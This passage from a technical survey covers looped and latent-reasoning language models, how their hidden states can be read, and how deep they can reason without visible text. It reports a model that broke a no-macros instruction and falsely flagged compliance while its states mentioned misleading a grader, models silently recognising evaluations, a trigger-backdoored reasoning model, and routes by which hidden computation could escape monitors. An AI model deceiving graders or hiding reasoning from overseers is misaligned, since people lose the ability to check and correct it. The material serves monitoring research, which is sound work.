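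Mixture-of-experts models can avoid this problem. Each layer holds many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, for example eight out of 64. Adding experts increases what the model can store but barely changes the arithmetic per token. A designer can therefore make a looped model narrower to offset the arithmetic added by the extra loop, then add experts until the model has as many parameters as before.

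### Loopie

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presented Loopie, a looped mixture-of-experts model that stores 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, whereas Ouro runs the whole stack of layers and then repeats it. In a test at 6 billion parameters, Loopie's order did slightly worse at first but did better after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

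Gao and colleagues set out to overturn the finding that extra parameters are worth more than extra loops. They started from the design of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an ordinary model with 48 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, and changed it in three steps:

1. They halved the stored layers to 24 and ran each one twice. The arithmetic stays the same, but training has to save only half as many intermediate results.
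2. They used the freed memory to process twice as many texts at a time on each chip, which is faster per text.
3. They spent the time saved on a larger model, until one training step took as long as it did for the original.

The result has 27 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers. Arithmetic grows roughly with the number of layers applied and the square of the width, so Loopie does

(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

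times as much per token as the original, in the same training time.

Gao and colleagues trained both designs on 800 billion tokens. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks was lower until about 600 billion tokens and higher from then on. Loopie also did better in four pairs of smaller models, in which the ordinary models had between 0.15 and 1 billion active parameters.

These results support the claim when models are compared at equal training time on particular hardware, but not at equal amounts of arithmetic. The speed-up comes entirely from fitting more texts on each chip, and an ordinary model might get some of it from chips with more memory, though Gao and colleagues report consistent gains on several kinds of chip. The advantage is also limited to training, because Loopie still has to do the extra arithmetic for every token when it is in use.

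The results of the finished Loopie model, which writes out its reasoning, are harder to interpret. It scored 83.75% on the 2025 AIME, the same as the released reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had ten times as much pretraining text. Qwen scored higher on 13 of the other 14 benchmarks. Loopie also had a further 2 trillion tokens of supervised training, so its good results after so little pretraining can't be credited to loops alone.

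### SMELT

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, matched more quantities at once. Their SMELT recipe, published in September 2026, runs the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice. It keeps arithmetic per token, stored parameters and attention cache within about 4% of an ordinary model's.

In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. SMELT runs the middle six layers twice, which makes 18 layer applications. It narrows the hidden states to 1,056 numbers to keep the computation about the same, since 18 × 1,056² is only 2% more than 12 × 1,280². Narrower layers hold fewer weights, so SMELT makes up the difference with 288 experts per layer instead of 192. It also uses smaller attention heads to limit the size of the cache, and halves what each looped layer adds to the hidden state.

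They chose the middle half and the two loops by experiment. More loops at the same arithmetic mean a thinner model, which did worse:

| Loops through the middle half | Layers applied | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 12 | 1.945 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.926 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.939 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.936 |

The team then trained 16 pairs of models, the largest with 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings. To compare the designs at any budget, they fitted a separate curve to each,

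error = *E* + *A*(1 − *S*)ᵇ / *F*ᵃ + *K* / *D*ᶜ,

where *F* is the arithmetic per token, *D* is the number of training tokens and *S* is roughly the share of the model that stays idle for each token. The other letters are fitted constants. *E* is the error that no amount of training removes, the middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as it reads more text. If a developer splits a total budget *C* = *F* × *D* in the best way, the error above *E* falls as *C* to the power −*ac*/(*a* + *c*). That exponent came out at −0.250 for SMELT and −0.237 for the ordinary models, so SMELT's lead grows with the budget.

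The table shows how much less training compute SMELT needs to reach the same error.

| SMELT's training budget | 85% idle | 95% idle | 97% idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 10.0% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 10²¹ operations | 18.0% | 15.8% | 14.7% |
| 10²² operations (extrapolated) | 23.5% | 20.9% | 19.6% |

The estimates are imprecise. The 10.0% saving has a 95% interval from 1% to 22%, and two of the three extrapolated intervals extend to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say predictions for budgets such as 10²⁵ operations would need training runs at that scale. The direction is still notable because Mixture-of-Recursions had lost most of its equal-compute lead at its largest budget.

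SMELT improved more than its lower prediction error would imply. On MMLU, the largest models scored 1.6 points higher than ordinary models with the same error would have. The saving was greatest on code, at 20.4%, and smallest on general web text, at 14.8%. Extra loops also helped more on long documents and on prompts with worked examples. None of these tests involved long written reasoning, and the team did not match running time. Layers that have to run one after another can be slower on chips even when the amount of arithmetic is the same.

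### The same depth without loops

Besides having loops, SMELT is deeper and narrower than the ordinary model, has more experts, and halves the outputs of some layers. *LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested which of these changes produced the gain. It turned an ordinary 12-layer model into a SMELT-style model in stages, adding the loops last.

Just before that last stage, their model had 18 layers, each with its own weights, and the 12 middle layers held 44 experts each. The looped version had six middle layers with 88 experts each and ran them twice. Both versions stored about the same number of parameters, did the same amount of arithmetic and applied 18 layers, so comparing them isolates the effect of reusing weights.

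The table gives the change in error on unseen text, in thousandths of a bit per byte, averaged over three training runs. One unit is about 0.1% of the total error, and negative numbers are improvements. AdamW and Muon are optimizers, the rules that turn training errors into weight changes.

| Stage | With AdamW | With Muon |
|---|---|---|
| More, narrower layers with smaller experts | −4.5 | −3.0 |
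| Experts rearranged, middle layers' outputs halved | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Middle layers looped | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| All changes together | −6.3 | −3.2 |

The loops had no measurable effect, since the change in the third row is smaller than the noise between runs. Switching the ordinary model from AdamW to Muon gained 23.6 units, nearly four times the gain from the whole recipe under AdamW.

Halving the outputs doesn't require loops either. If a layer multiplies its result by *a* before adding it to the hidden state, the network depends on *a* and the layer's last weight matrix *W* only through their product, *aW*. Tian and colleagues proved that training *W* with learning rate η gives essentially the same network as removing *a*, starting from *aW* and using learning rate *a*η, with a matching change in weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero). Halving therefore amounts to slower learning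 in those layers. It improved the unlooped 18-layer model by 3.6 units under AdamW and made no reliable difference under Muon.

Tian and colleagues also tested looping as a way to use extra compute. Running the middle six layers of the 12-layer model twice, without narrowing anything, used 31% more arithmetic and gained 11.5 units under Muon. A model with 18 separate layers and fewer experts in each gained 10.4 units with the same arithmetic and parameters. They estimated that training the original model on 31% more text would have gained about 13.4 units. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) found that doubling the loops and doubling the experts gave similar gains, but as Tian and colleagues point out, it did not include an unlooped model with equal parameters and compute.

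This is strong evidence that SMELT's benefit at small scale comes from depth and shape, which an ordinary mixture-of-experts model can copy, but it is weaker evidence about large models. Tian and colleagues' largest training runs used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, near the bottom of the range in SMELT's table of savings, and the rest used less than 10²⁰. Their largest models stored 3 billion parameters, and most results outside the main setting come from a single training run. In those larger models, loops improved the error by 1.1 to 1.3 units under Muon. That improvement is within the noise, but it is also about a fifth to a quarter of the recipe's gain.

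The two teams also disagree about whether extra depth helps ordinary models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary 18-layer model did worse than a 12-layer one, so extra depth helped only when layers shared weights. They suggest that shared layers are easier to train because each receives corrections from both passes. Tian and colleagues found that 18 separate layers did better than 12 with both optimizers. The experiments used different data, learning-rate schedules and training lengths, and nobody has found out which difference matters. The answer would decide whether loops help at larger scale, because sharing weights is an advantage if ordinary models can't make good use of the extra depth.

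### Larger models and shorter answers

On 23 November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, the largest openly described looped model so far, which has 750 billion parameters and runs a group of its layers twice. Z.ai says that it performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, notes that the announcement gives no benchmark scores for the model itself. Even if the claim is right, it compares parameter counts and leaves out the computation used by the second pass, so it doesn't settle how looped models perform at equal computation.

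Z.ai added the loop to a model it had already pretrained. Tian and colleagues report that Z.ai's developers found gains at equal parameter count with about 10% more training compute. The developers also say that looped models trained from scratch still do worse than ordinary ones at equal pretraining compute, which conflicts with the SMELT results.

All these comparisons measure compute per token or per training run, but a user pays for a finished answer. A looped model that does 31% more arithmetic per token uses about the same total if its answers are 24% shorter. In *GLM-5.4*, Willison (2026) quotes the developer Thinking Machines as saying that its Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times, reaches the right answer in fewer tokens. SMELT and LoopTitan can't test this because they mainly compare how well models predict existing text. Gao and colleagues report Loopie's accuracy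 but not the length of its solutions. If loops do offset their extra arithmetic by shortening the written reasoning, monitors would have less of that reasoning to read.

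## Interpretability studies of latent reasoning models

When a model writes less of its reasoning, a monitor can try to read its hidden states instead. Researchers mainly use three tools for this:

- The *logit lens* takes a hidden state from partway through the computation and applies the model's final step to it, the one that turns a hidden state into next-token probabilities. The most likely tokens suggest what the model would write if it had to stop there.
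- A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from hidden states, such as whether the final answer will be right.
- An *intervention* corrupts a hidden state, or replaces it with one from another problem, to see whether the answer changes.

The logit lens and probes can show what information a state contains, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

### Whether continuous thoughts affect the answer

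In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the ProntoQA logic puzzles, both with written steps and with five Coconut-style continuous thoughts. They then gave the models exam questions from MMLU and had each model answer one question using the reasoning it had produced for another.

| Model | Written steps: accuracy before → after the swap | Answers changed | Continuous thoughts: accuracy before → after | Answers changed |
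|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

The models lost 19 to 50 points with the wrong written steps, but at most 3.4 with the wrong thoughts. In another experiment, the researchers pushed hidden states in a direction that a probe associated with harmless requests, which should make a model comply with a harmful one. With the two Llama models, this worked on at least half of the prompts when applied to the written steps, but on 5% and 0% when applied to the thoughts. With Qwen and Falcon, it worked at most 12% of the time in either case.

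Zhang and colleagues concluded that the thoughts are placeholders, but their models had learned to use thoughts only on ProntoQA, where Coconut's original results had already shown that the training curriculum accounted for nearly all of the performance. Many MMLU questions also test knowledge more than step-by-step reasoning, so answering them may have required little use of the thoughts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested Coconut and CODI on the tasks they were trained for, using GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They cut the reasoning off after zero to five of the six thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it. On GSM8K maths problems, the latent models needed some of their thoughts.

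They also trained models that could answer immediately, with written steps or with latent thoughts, so that all three modes shared the same training. On the logic puzzles, these models did no better with latent thoughts than when answering immediately. On GSM8K, two of the four models scored higher with latent thoughts than with immediate answers, by 0.9 and 5.9 points, and all four scored higher with written steps than with latent thoughts, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

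*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) provides the best evidence that latent thoughts can perform part of the reasoning. It used pairs of eight-step graph puzzles that had different answers but differed only in one connection, at a chosen distance along the path. The researchers took the latent state at one thought on the first puzzle and put it into the same thought on the second. In one of the latent designs tested, swaps from the early thoughts onward could redirect the answer when the puzzles differed near the start of the path, but only swaps at later thoughts could do so when they differed further along. A search that moves outward from the starting point would produce this pattern. Each thought seemed to cover more than one step of the path.

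### What the thoughts contain

In one GSM8K problem, a crossword takes ten minutes and a sudoku five, and the model has to find the total time for three crosswords and eight sudokus. The intermediate results are 30 and 40, and the answer is 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's GPT-2 model, the top tokens for three of the latent thoughts were 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

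A program checked for this at scale by working backwards from the answer through the ten most likely tokens for each thought, looking for the numbers in a known solution. It found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models got right, depending on the model. Solutions from unrelated problems turned up 2% to 8% of the time. The program could also use numbers from the question. Without those, its success rate fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. Those models seem to store the results of steps but not the numbers that go into them.

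Another of their methods does not need a known solution. They guess which calculation a thought represents, change a number in the question, and check whether the decoded result changes to match. For Coconut's GPT-2 model, this verified a full chain of steps behind 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed, and 67% when all three did. It verified far fewer chains behind wrong answers. With the larger Llama model, Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower, but CODI's changed little, so thoughts may become harder to read in larger models for some designs.

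Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational, since a solution that can be decoded may not be the one the model used. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues also replaced hidden states in a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B working on three-step maths problems. They found the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six thoughts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) extends the approach to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Shifting the stored thoughts along directions that probes had identified improved the models' performance without changing their weights.

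These findings cover short problems. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) found intermediate results in tasks with fewer than three steps. The models were also all trained on written solutions, which may be why their latent thoughts resemble written steps. LOTUS is an extreme case because each of its positions was trained to predict a token of a worked solution. Fan and colleagues decoded its states into the expected steps and sometimes into valid alternatives. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning during pretraining.

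### Detecting bad reasoning with a probe

A monitor might not need to read every step if a probe could flag the suspicious ones. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a Coconut-style GPT-2 on 10,000 social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, and tested it on 1,000 others. A special token in the prompt, the arming trigger, switched the hidden reasoning to the immoral line, but 91.7% of outputs were still moral. Adding a second token, the release trigger, let the immoral action through, and only 12.4% of outputs were moral.

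Ramjee trained a probe on each thought to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested whether it could also tell prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, two kinds of prompt that produce much the same output. Accuracy on this test fell steadily from 89.4% on the first thought to 58.3% on the sixth (guessing would score 50%). Ramjee suggests that the model plans early and suppresses the plan later, and recommends that monitors concentrate on early thoughts.

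A simpler possible explanation is that the probe picked up traces of the arming trigger, which is present on only one side of both comparisons. Those traces could also fade from one thought to the next. A model that schemed without a planted trigger would have no such token in its prompt.

### Looking for steps inside a loop

The training of looped models such as Huginn doesn't require the loops to imitate written steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn. They gave it arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to reply with only the answer, and ran it for 16 loops. If the model worked through 2 × 3 + 1 in order, for example, 6 should become a likely token in early loops and 7 in later ones.

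The researchers tracked the intermediate and final answers on 67 sums that Huginn got right. Both answers became likely within the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked above the intermediate one. In most cases the order reversed at around the sixth loop, which the researchers did not explain. They found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought but could not rule one out. Huginn solved only 19% of sums of this kind, so the findings come from a model that usually failed at the task.

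The decoded tokens also depended on the tool. The logit lens gave mostly numbers after the first three of Huginn's four repeated layers, but words such as "friendships" after the fourth. When the researchers passed the state through Huginn's two final layers before decoding it, they got almost all numbers after the fourth layer and almost none after the first two.

Extra loops did not make up for the lack of written steps either. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K problems without writing out its steps, it scored 3.1% with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and it did no better with up to 256. With written steps and 64 loops, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking.

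Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found more structure in the same model, Huginn, by tracking its preferred answer. Huginn was trained with random loop counts, so its final layers can turn the state after any loop into a usable prediction. Cui and Ye read out that prediction after each of 30 loops on 260 four-choice questions. One question was what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish. Huginn's top answer was "fish" at first, then changed to "echinoderm".

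In 32% of cases, Huginn held one answer for at least three loops and then switched to another, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. In 72% of the switches, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but 33% is fairer because there are three wrong options. Only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. When none of the options was right, the model stayed undecided through all 30 loops.

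The model also took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible, by 54% according to the body of the paper. According to the abstract, implausible options shortened the search by 54%, which would be a larger effect. A five-week project that BlueDot published also found that Huginn's decoded answers shifted from wrong to right across loops.

The two Huginn studies are compatible. Decoded predictions show which answer the model currently favours, but neither study recovered a sequence of intermediate results leading to that answer.

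Lam-Muir found the same limit in the 30-million-parameter model that had learned 2,000 invented facts. On questions linking ten facts, none of the nine intermediate answers ranked high enough in the logit lens to count as readable, at any loop or stage of training tested. The final answer appeared within a single loop. For questions linking five facts, the correct answer's score typically went from 0.6 below its strongest rival to 6.6 above it, which raised its odds against that rival from about 1:2 to about 760:1.

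After that loop the hidden state kept moving, but about 96% of the movement (measured by squared length) was along its existing direction. The model's output step ignores the state's length, so someone monitoring the model can't assume it is still working on the question just because the state is changing. Lam-Muir looked for the intermediate facts only with the logit lens, so they may be present in a form that the lens can't detect. Training may also matter. Lam-Muir points to DiscoLoop, a design that loops token embeddings together with hidden states, where intermediate facts were readable on two-step questions.

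### Whether loops make a model easier to monitor

Cui and Ye consider looped models unusually transparent, writing that "the reasoning is the trajectory, and the trajectory is readable". They argue that a model trained with varying loop counts has to keep its state in a form that could produce an answer after any loop, a constraint that the middle layers of an ordinary model don't have. After reports in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra uses looping, other researchers made the same point and suggested logging the prediction from every loop for a monitor to read alongside the chain of thought. One researcher who tried this on Ouro found that the prediction stayed the same across all loops for more than 95% of tokens, so a monitor of such a model could concentrate on the rest.

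Others reply that one predicted token per loop reveals far less than a coherent written argument. If a coding agent decided during its loops to weaken a security check, the decoded predictions might show "true" changing to "false" at one point in the code, but not the reason. Many changes between loops also affect only the phrasing.

The readable part of a hidden state may also not be what the model uses to reach its answer. In a written chain of thought, each token is fed back into the model, but here the next loop continues from the full hidden state, which can hold much that the decoded prediction leaves out. Lam-Muir's model reached correct answers through intermediate facts that never appeared in its predictions.

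Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, found that extra loops narrow the gap between the information in a looped model's internal states and its output, but partly because the internal information gets worse. A close match between states and output is therefore not enough to show that a model is transparent.

Most of this evidence comes from Huginn, which receives the prompt again on every loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such models from those like Ouro, which carry the prompt only in the looped state. Findings from one kind may not hold for the other. For Ouro, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to rank finished answers by quality worked better on later loops.

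A looped model may be easier to interpret than an ordinary model with the same total depth, because its states are closer to valid outputs. It is probably harder to interpret than the same layers run once, because it does more hidden computation.

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* makes a related case for continuous thoughts. It predicts that written reasoning will stop being a reliable guide as models grow, and argues that a vector that compresses a whole thought is easier to interpret. The maths results with Coconut and CODI partly support this, but only for problems with a few steps. Latent states have been easiest to read in models designed to tie them to words, such as DiffusionGemma.

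### Translating hidden states into text

A single token is a poor summary of a vector with thousands of numbers. In May 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a hidden state in several short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study:

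1. The *verbalizer* receives a hidden state in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
2. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the model's lower layers, reads the description and tries to rebuild the original state from it.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use them better.

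They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h* is the real state, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English, and some early runs drifted into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on a Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each state. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the words have their ordinary meanings rather than serving as a private code.

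The descriptions sometimes revealed things that a model had not written. Claude Mythos Preview, told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway and added a flag stating that it had not. The descriptions of its hidden states referred to misleading a grader, but its written output did not. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions mentioned being evaluated in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being evaluated in its written output.

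An intervention suggests that the descriptions capture something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and rebuilt the state from both the original and edited descriptions. When they added the difference between the two rebuilt states to the real state, the model switched to rhyming with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

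The descriptions also contain made-up details. For example, a description of a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) attributes such errors partly to the verbalizer's tendency, as a language model, to fill in plausible details. The paper proposes a different training method. A 4-billion-parameter verbalizer trained this way described the states of larger models better than verbalizers built from those models did.

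Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied natural language autoencoders to Claude models and to open models such as Gemma 3 27B, but there appears to be no published test of the method on a latent reasoning model. The number of tokens needed would be an obstacle for looped models. A four-loop model writing a 1,000-token answer has 4,000 states, and describing each in about 500 tokens would take 2 million tokens. Describing six continuous thoughts would take only about 3,000.

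For continuous thoughts, the verbalizer's initial training is the harder part, because it relies on summaries of the text leading up to each state. After a long run of thoughts, the only text is the question, so a summary could not cover what the thoughts had worked out. The reinforcement learning stage needs no summaries and might still teach the verbalizer to describe these states. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that models hold some information in a form they cannot put into words, and nobody knows how much of a long latent computation would be in that form.

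## Calculations of how deep a model can reason without text

Developers can calculate how long a chain of reasoning could fit inside a model's hidden states, even if nobody can reliably read those states. The calculation requires only the architecture, so they can do it before training starts.

### Counting steps in a circuit

Counting a model's layers is an unclear way to measure how deep it can reason without text, because it isn't clear what should count as a layer. A normalisation step, for example, could be its own layer or part of another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) instead uses a measure from complexity theory. It breaks a network into gates that each take in at most two numbers, and counts the gates along the longest path from input to output. Adding *n* numbers takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉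 steps, because the gates can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

Take a toy network with one input, two layers of four numbers and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four products and applies the function again, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds, which takes 1 + 2 = 3.

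Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of sequential computation between two points that a person can interpret. In an ordinary language model, every token is such a point, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise an enormous table of every possible answer could replace any network at very low depth. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. For the Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the context, the bounds are:

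| Model | Depth at *T* tokens | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

Context length contributes only 340 of the 27B model's 11,662 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that takes seconds to calculate a bound, though its figures are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Experts run in parallel, so adding more of them increases the number of parameters but not the number of steps.

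### Which points count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether people can use the information at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is whether training shaped the point mainly to imitate human writing or to look good to people.

In September 2026 the nonprofit Redwood Research published a more specific but fairly permissive version of the second test. It accepts a point as interpretable under three conditions:

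1. The model originally learned to produce the output there by predicting material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
2. The output consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a plain function.
3. The developers have not changed the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data.

The third condition rules out using a natural language autoencoder to turn each hidden state into paragraphs and then back into a hidden state for the next pass. The transcript would be in English, but the English would only encode the vectors. Redwood also rules out any training that sends gradients back through the tokens.

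The definition deliberately ignores how readable the text is. If reinforcement learning garbles a chain of thought, its tokens still count as interpretable. Redwood accepts this because it wants a number that people can determine before training. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that began as language, but people may no longer be able to follow them.

DiffusionGemma's opaque depth is close to Gemma 4's only if the states between its passes count as readable. Engels and colleagues could translate most of those states into tokens. Redwood's rule still doesn't count them as readable, and Redwood expects such translation to work less well as models grow.

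### A formula for ordinary transformers

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17),

where the width is the number of entries in the hidden state and the context is in tokens. Consider a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Almost all of each layer's depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers:

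| Operation in one layer | Numbers to add | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the vectors that attention compares | 4,096 | 12 |
| Compare two positions | 128 | 7 |
| Gather information from the whole context | 131,072 | 17 |
| Combine the results of attention | 4,096 | 12 |
| First half of the feed-forward network | 4,096 | 12 |
| Second half of the feed-forward network | 16,384 | 14 |
| Everything else | | 8 |

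At 82 steps per layer, a forward pass through 60 layers takes 4,920 steps. Running the whole stack twice takes 9,840, and a chain of 1,000 continuous thoughts takes 4.92 million.

For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to Redwood's detailed calculation of 1,954. DeepMind's bound for the same model is 4,490. Redwood lets one gate perform any operation on two 32-bit values, which can take several of DeepMind's gates, so figures from the two methods are not comparable. Redwood suggests that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both by the same rules.

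Ordinary models get deeper slowly. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If parameters grow as the square root of training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year and doubles every three to four years. Adding a second loop doubles depth immediately.

The measure can also overstate how deeply a model can reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, runs two normalisation routines of about 100 steps each in every layer. These add 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 steps to the path, but each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any planning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition.

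### How the designs compare

The table applies Redwood's classification to the 60-layer model. The loop and step counts are examples.

| Design | Effect on depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought, even if garbled | None | 4,920 |
| Diffusion that passes only tokens between passes (LLaDA, Dream) | Little or none | About 4,920 |
| Compressed running state instead of full attention (Mamba, DeltaNet) | Moderate increase | Above 4,920 |
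| Looped transformer | Multiplied by the loop count | 9,840 with 2 loops |
| Diffusion that also passes hidden states (DiffusionGemma) | Multiplied by the passes per draft | 59,040 with 12 passes |
| Invented tokens (abstract chain of thought) | Multiplied by the number of tokens | 492,000 with 100 tokens |
| Continuous thoughts (Coconut) | Multiplied by the number of thoughts | 4.92 million with 1,000 thoughts |

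Mamba and DeltaNet pass a hidden state from token to token, but a parallel calculation can produce the same state in far fewer steps. Depth is defined by the shallowest calculation, so counting the token-by-token steps would overstate it.

Invented tokens are the most debatable entry. Each carries only a few bits, so a rule based only on how much information a token carries would group them with ordinary text. Redwood considered such a rule but kept its own, because a model could use meaningless symbols to reason in ways that are hard to follow.

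The full-bandwidth transformer counts as a continuous-thought model because it passes a hidden state along with each token, even though it writes an ordinary token at every step. It also shows how loose the bound on reasoning depth can be, since three parallel passes were enough to reconstruct nearly everything it had computed over hundreds of tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a model could save vectors to memory and read them in later conversations, which would extend the chain of computation without text with no fixed limit. Redwood warns that a thousand agents that exchange vectors can do far more hidden computation than one agent, even if the longest chain is the same length. It therefore suggests tracking the total computation done without text in between, as well as depth.

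### Hidden paths through a shared cache

The figure for looped transformers assumes that every loop keeps its own attention cache. Loop 5 at a new token then reads only what loop 5 stored for earlier tokens, so hidden results can't pass from a later loop back to an earlier one. Separate caches take a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a fixed number of slots, *k*, and had loop *i* read and write slot *i* mod *k*. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored.

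The first loop of the next token can therefore read the previous token's state from loop 17, which is now in slot 1. The new token can build on that state for 16 more loops and leave the result in the same slot for the token after it. If each token gets 32 loops, the hidden chain can grow by 16 loops per token. Over 1,000 tokens, even if the visible words are filler, it could reach about 16,000 loops of four layers, or 64,000 layers, compared with 132 for a single token.

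Whether sharing has this effect depends on which loops' entries the model reuses:

- In *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026), from the company NXAI and Johannes Kepler University Linz, selected loops write entries and later loops reuse them. Information moves only from earlier loops to later ones, so the hidden chain stays short. Performance stayed close to that of a model with separate caches.
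- Reusing only the first loop's entries is also safe in this respect. One variant of Mixture-of-Recursions does this, according to *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026).
- Reusing the last loop's entries opens the path. With four loops, each token can add three to the chain.
- Averaging the entries from all loops opens it too, since the average includes the late ones. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026), averaging scored higher than separate caches on HellaSwag.

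In Ouro, reusing the last loop's cache entries, the option that lets the chain of computation grow, preserved accuracy, but reusing the first loop's did not.

Huginn probably makes little use of this path through the shared cache. Geiping and colleagues added the sharing after training, so the model couldn't learn to use it. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) also found that Huginn's cached states change less with each loop as they settle towards a fixed point, which would leave little new to pass on. A model trained with a shared cache from the start might learn to use it. A depth figure for a single token is therefore not enough to bound the length of the hidden chain in a whole answer unless the developer also describes the cache. This applies to OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

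### How much depth is too much

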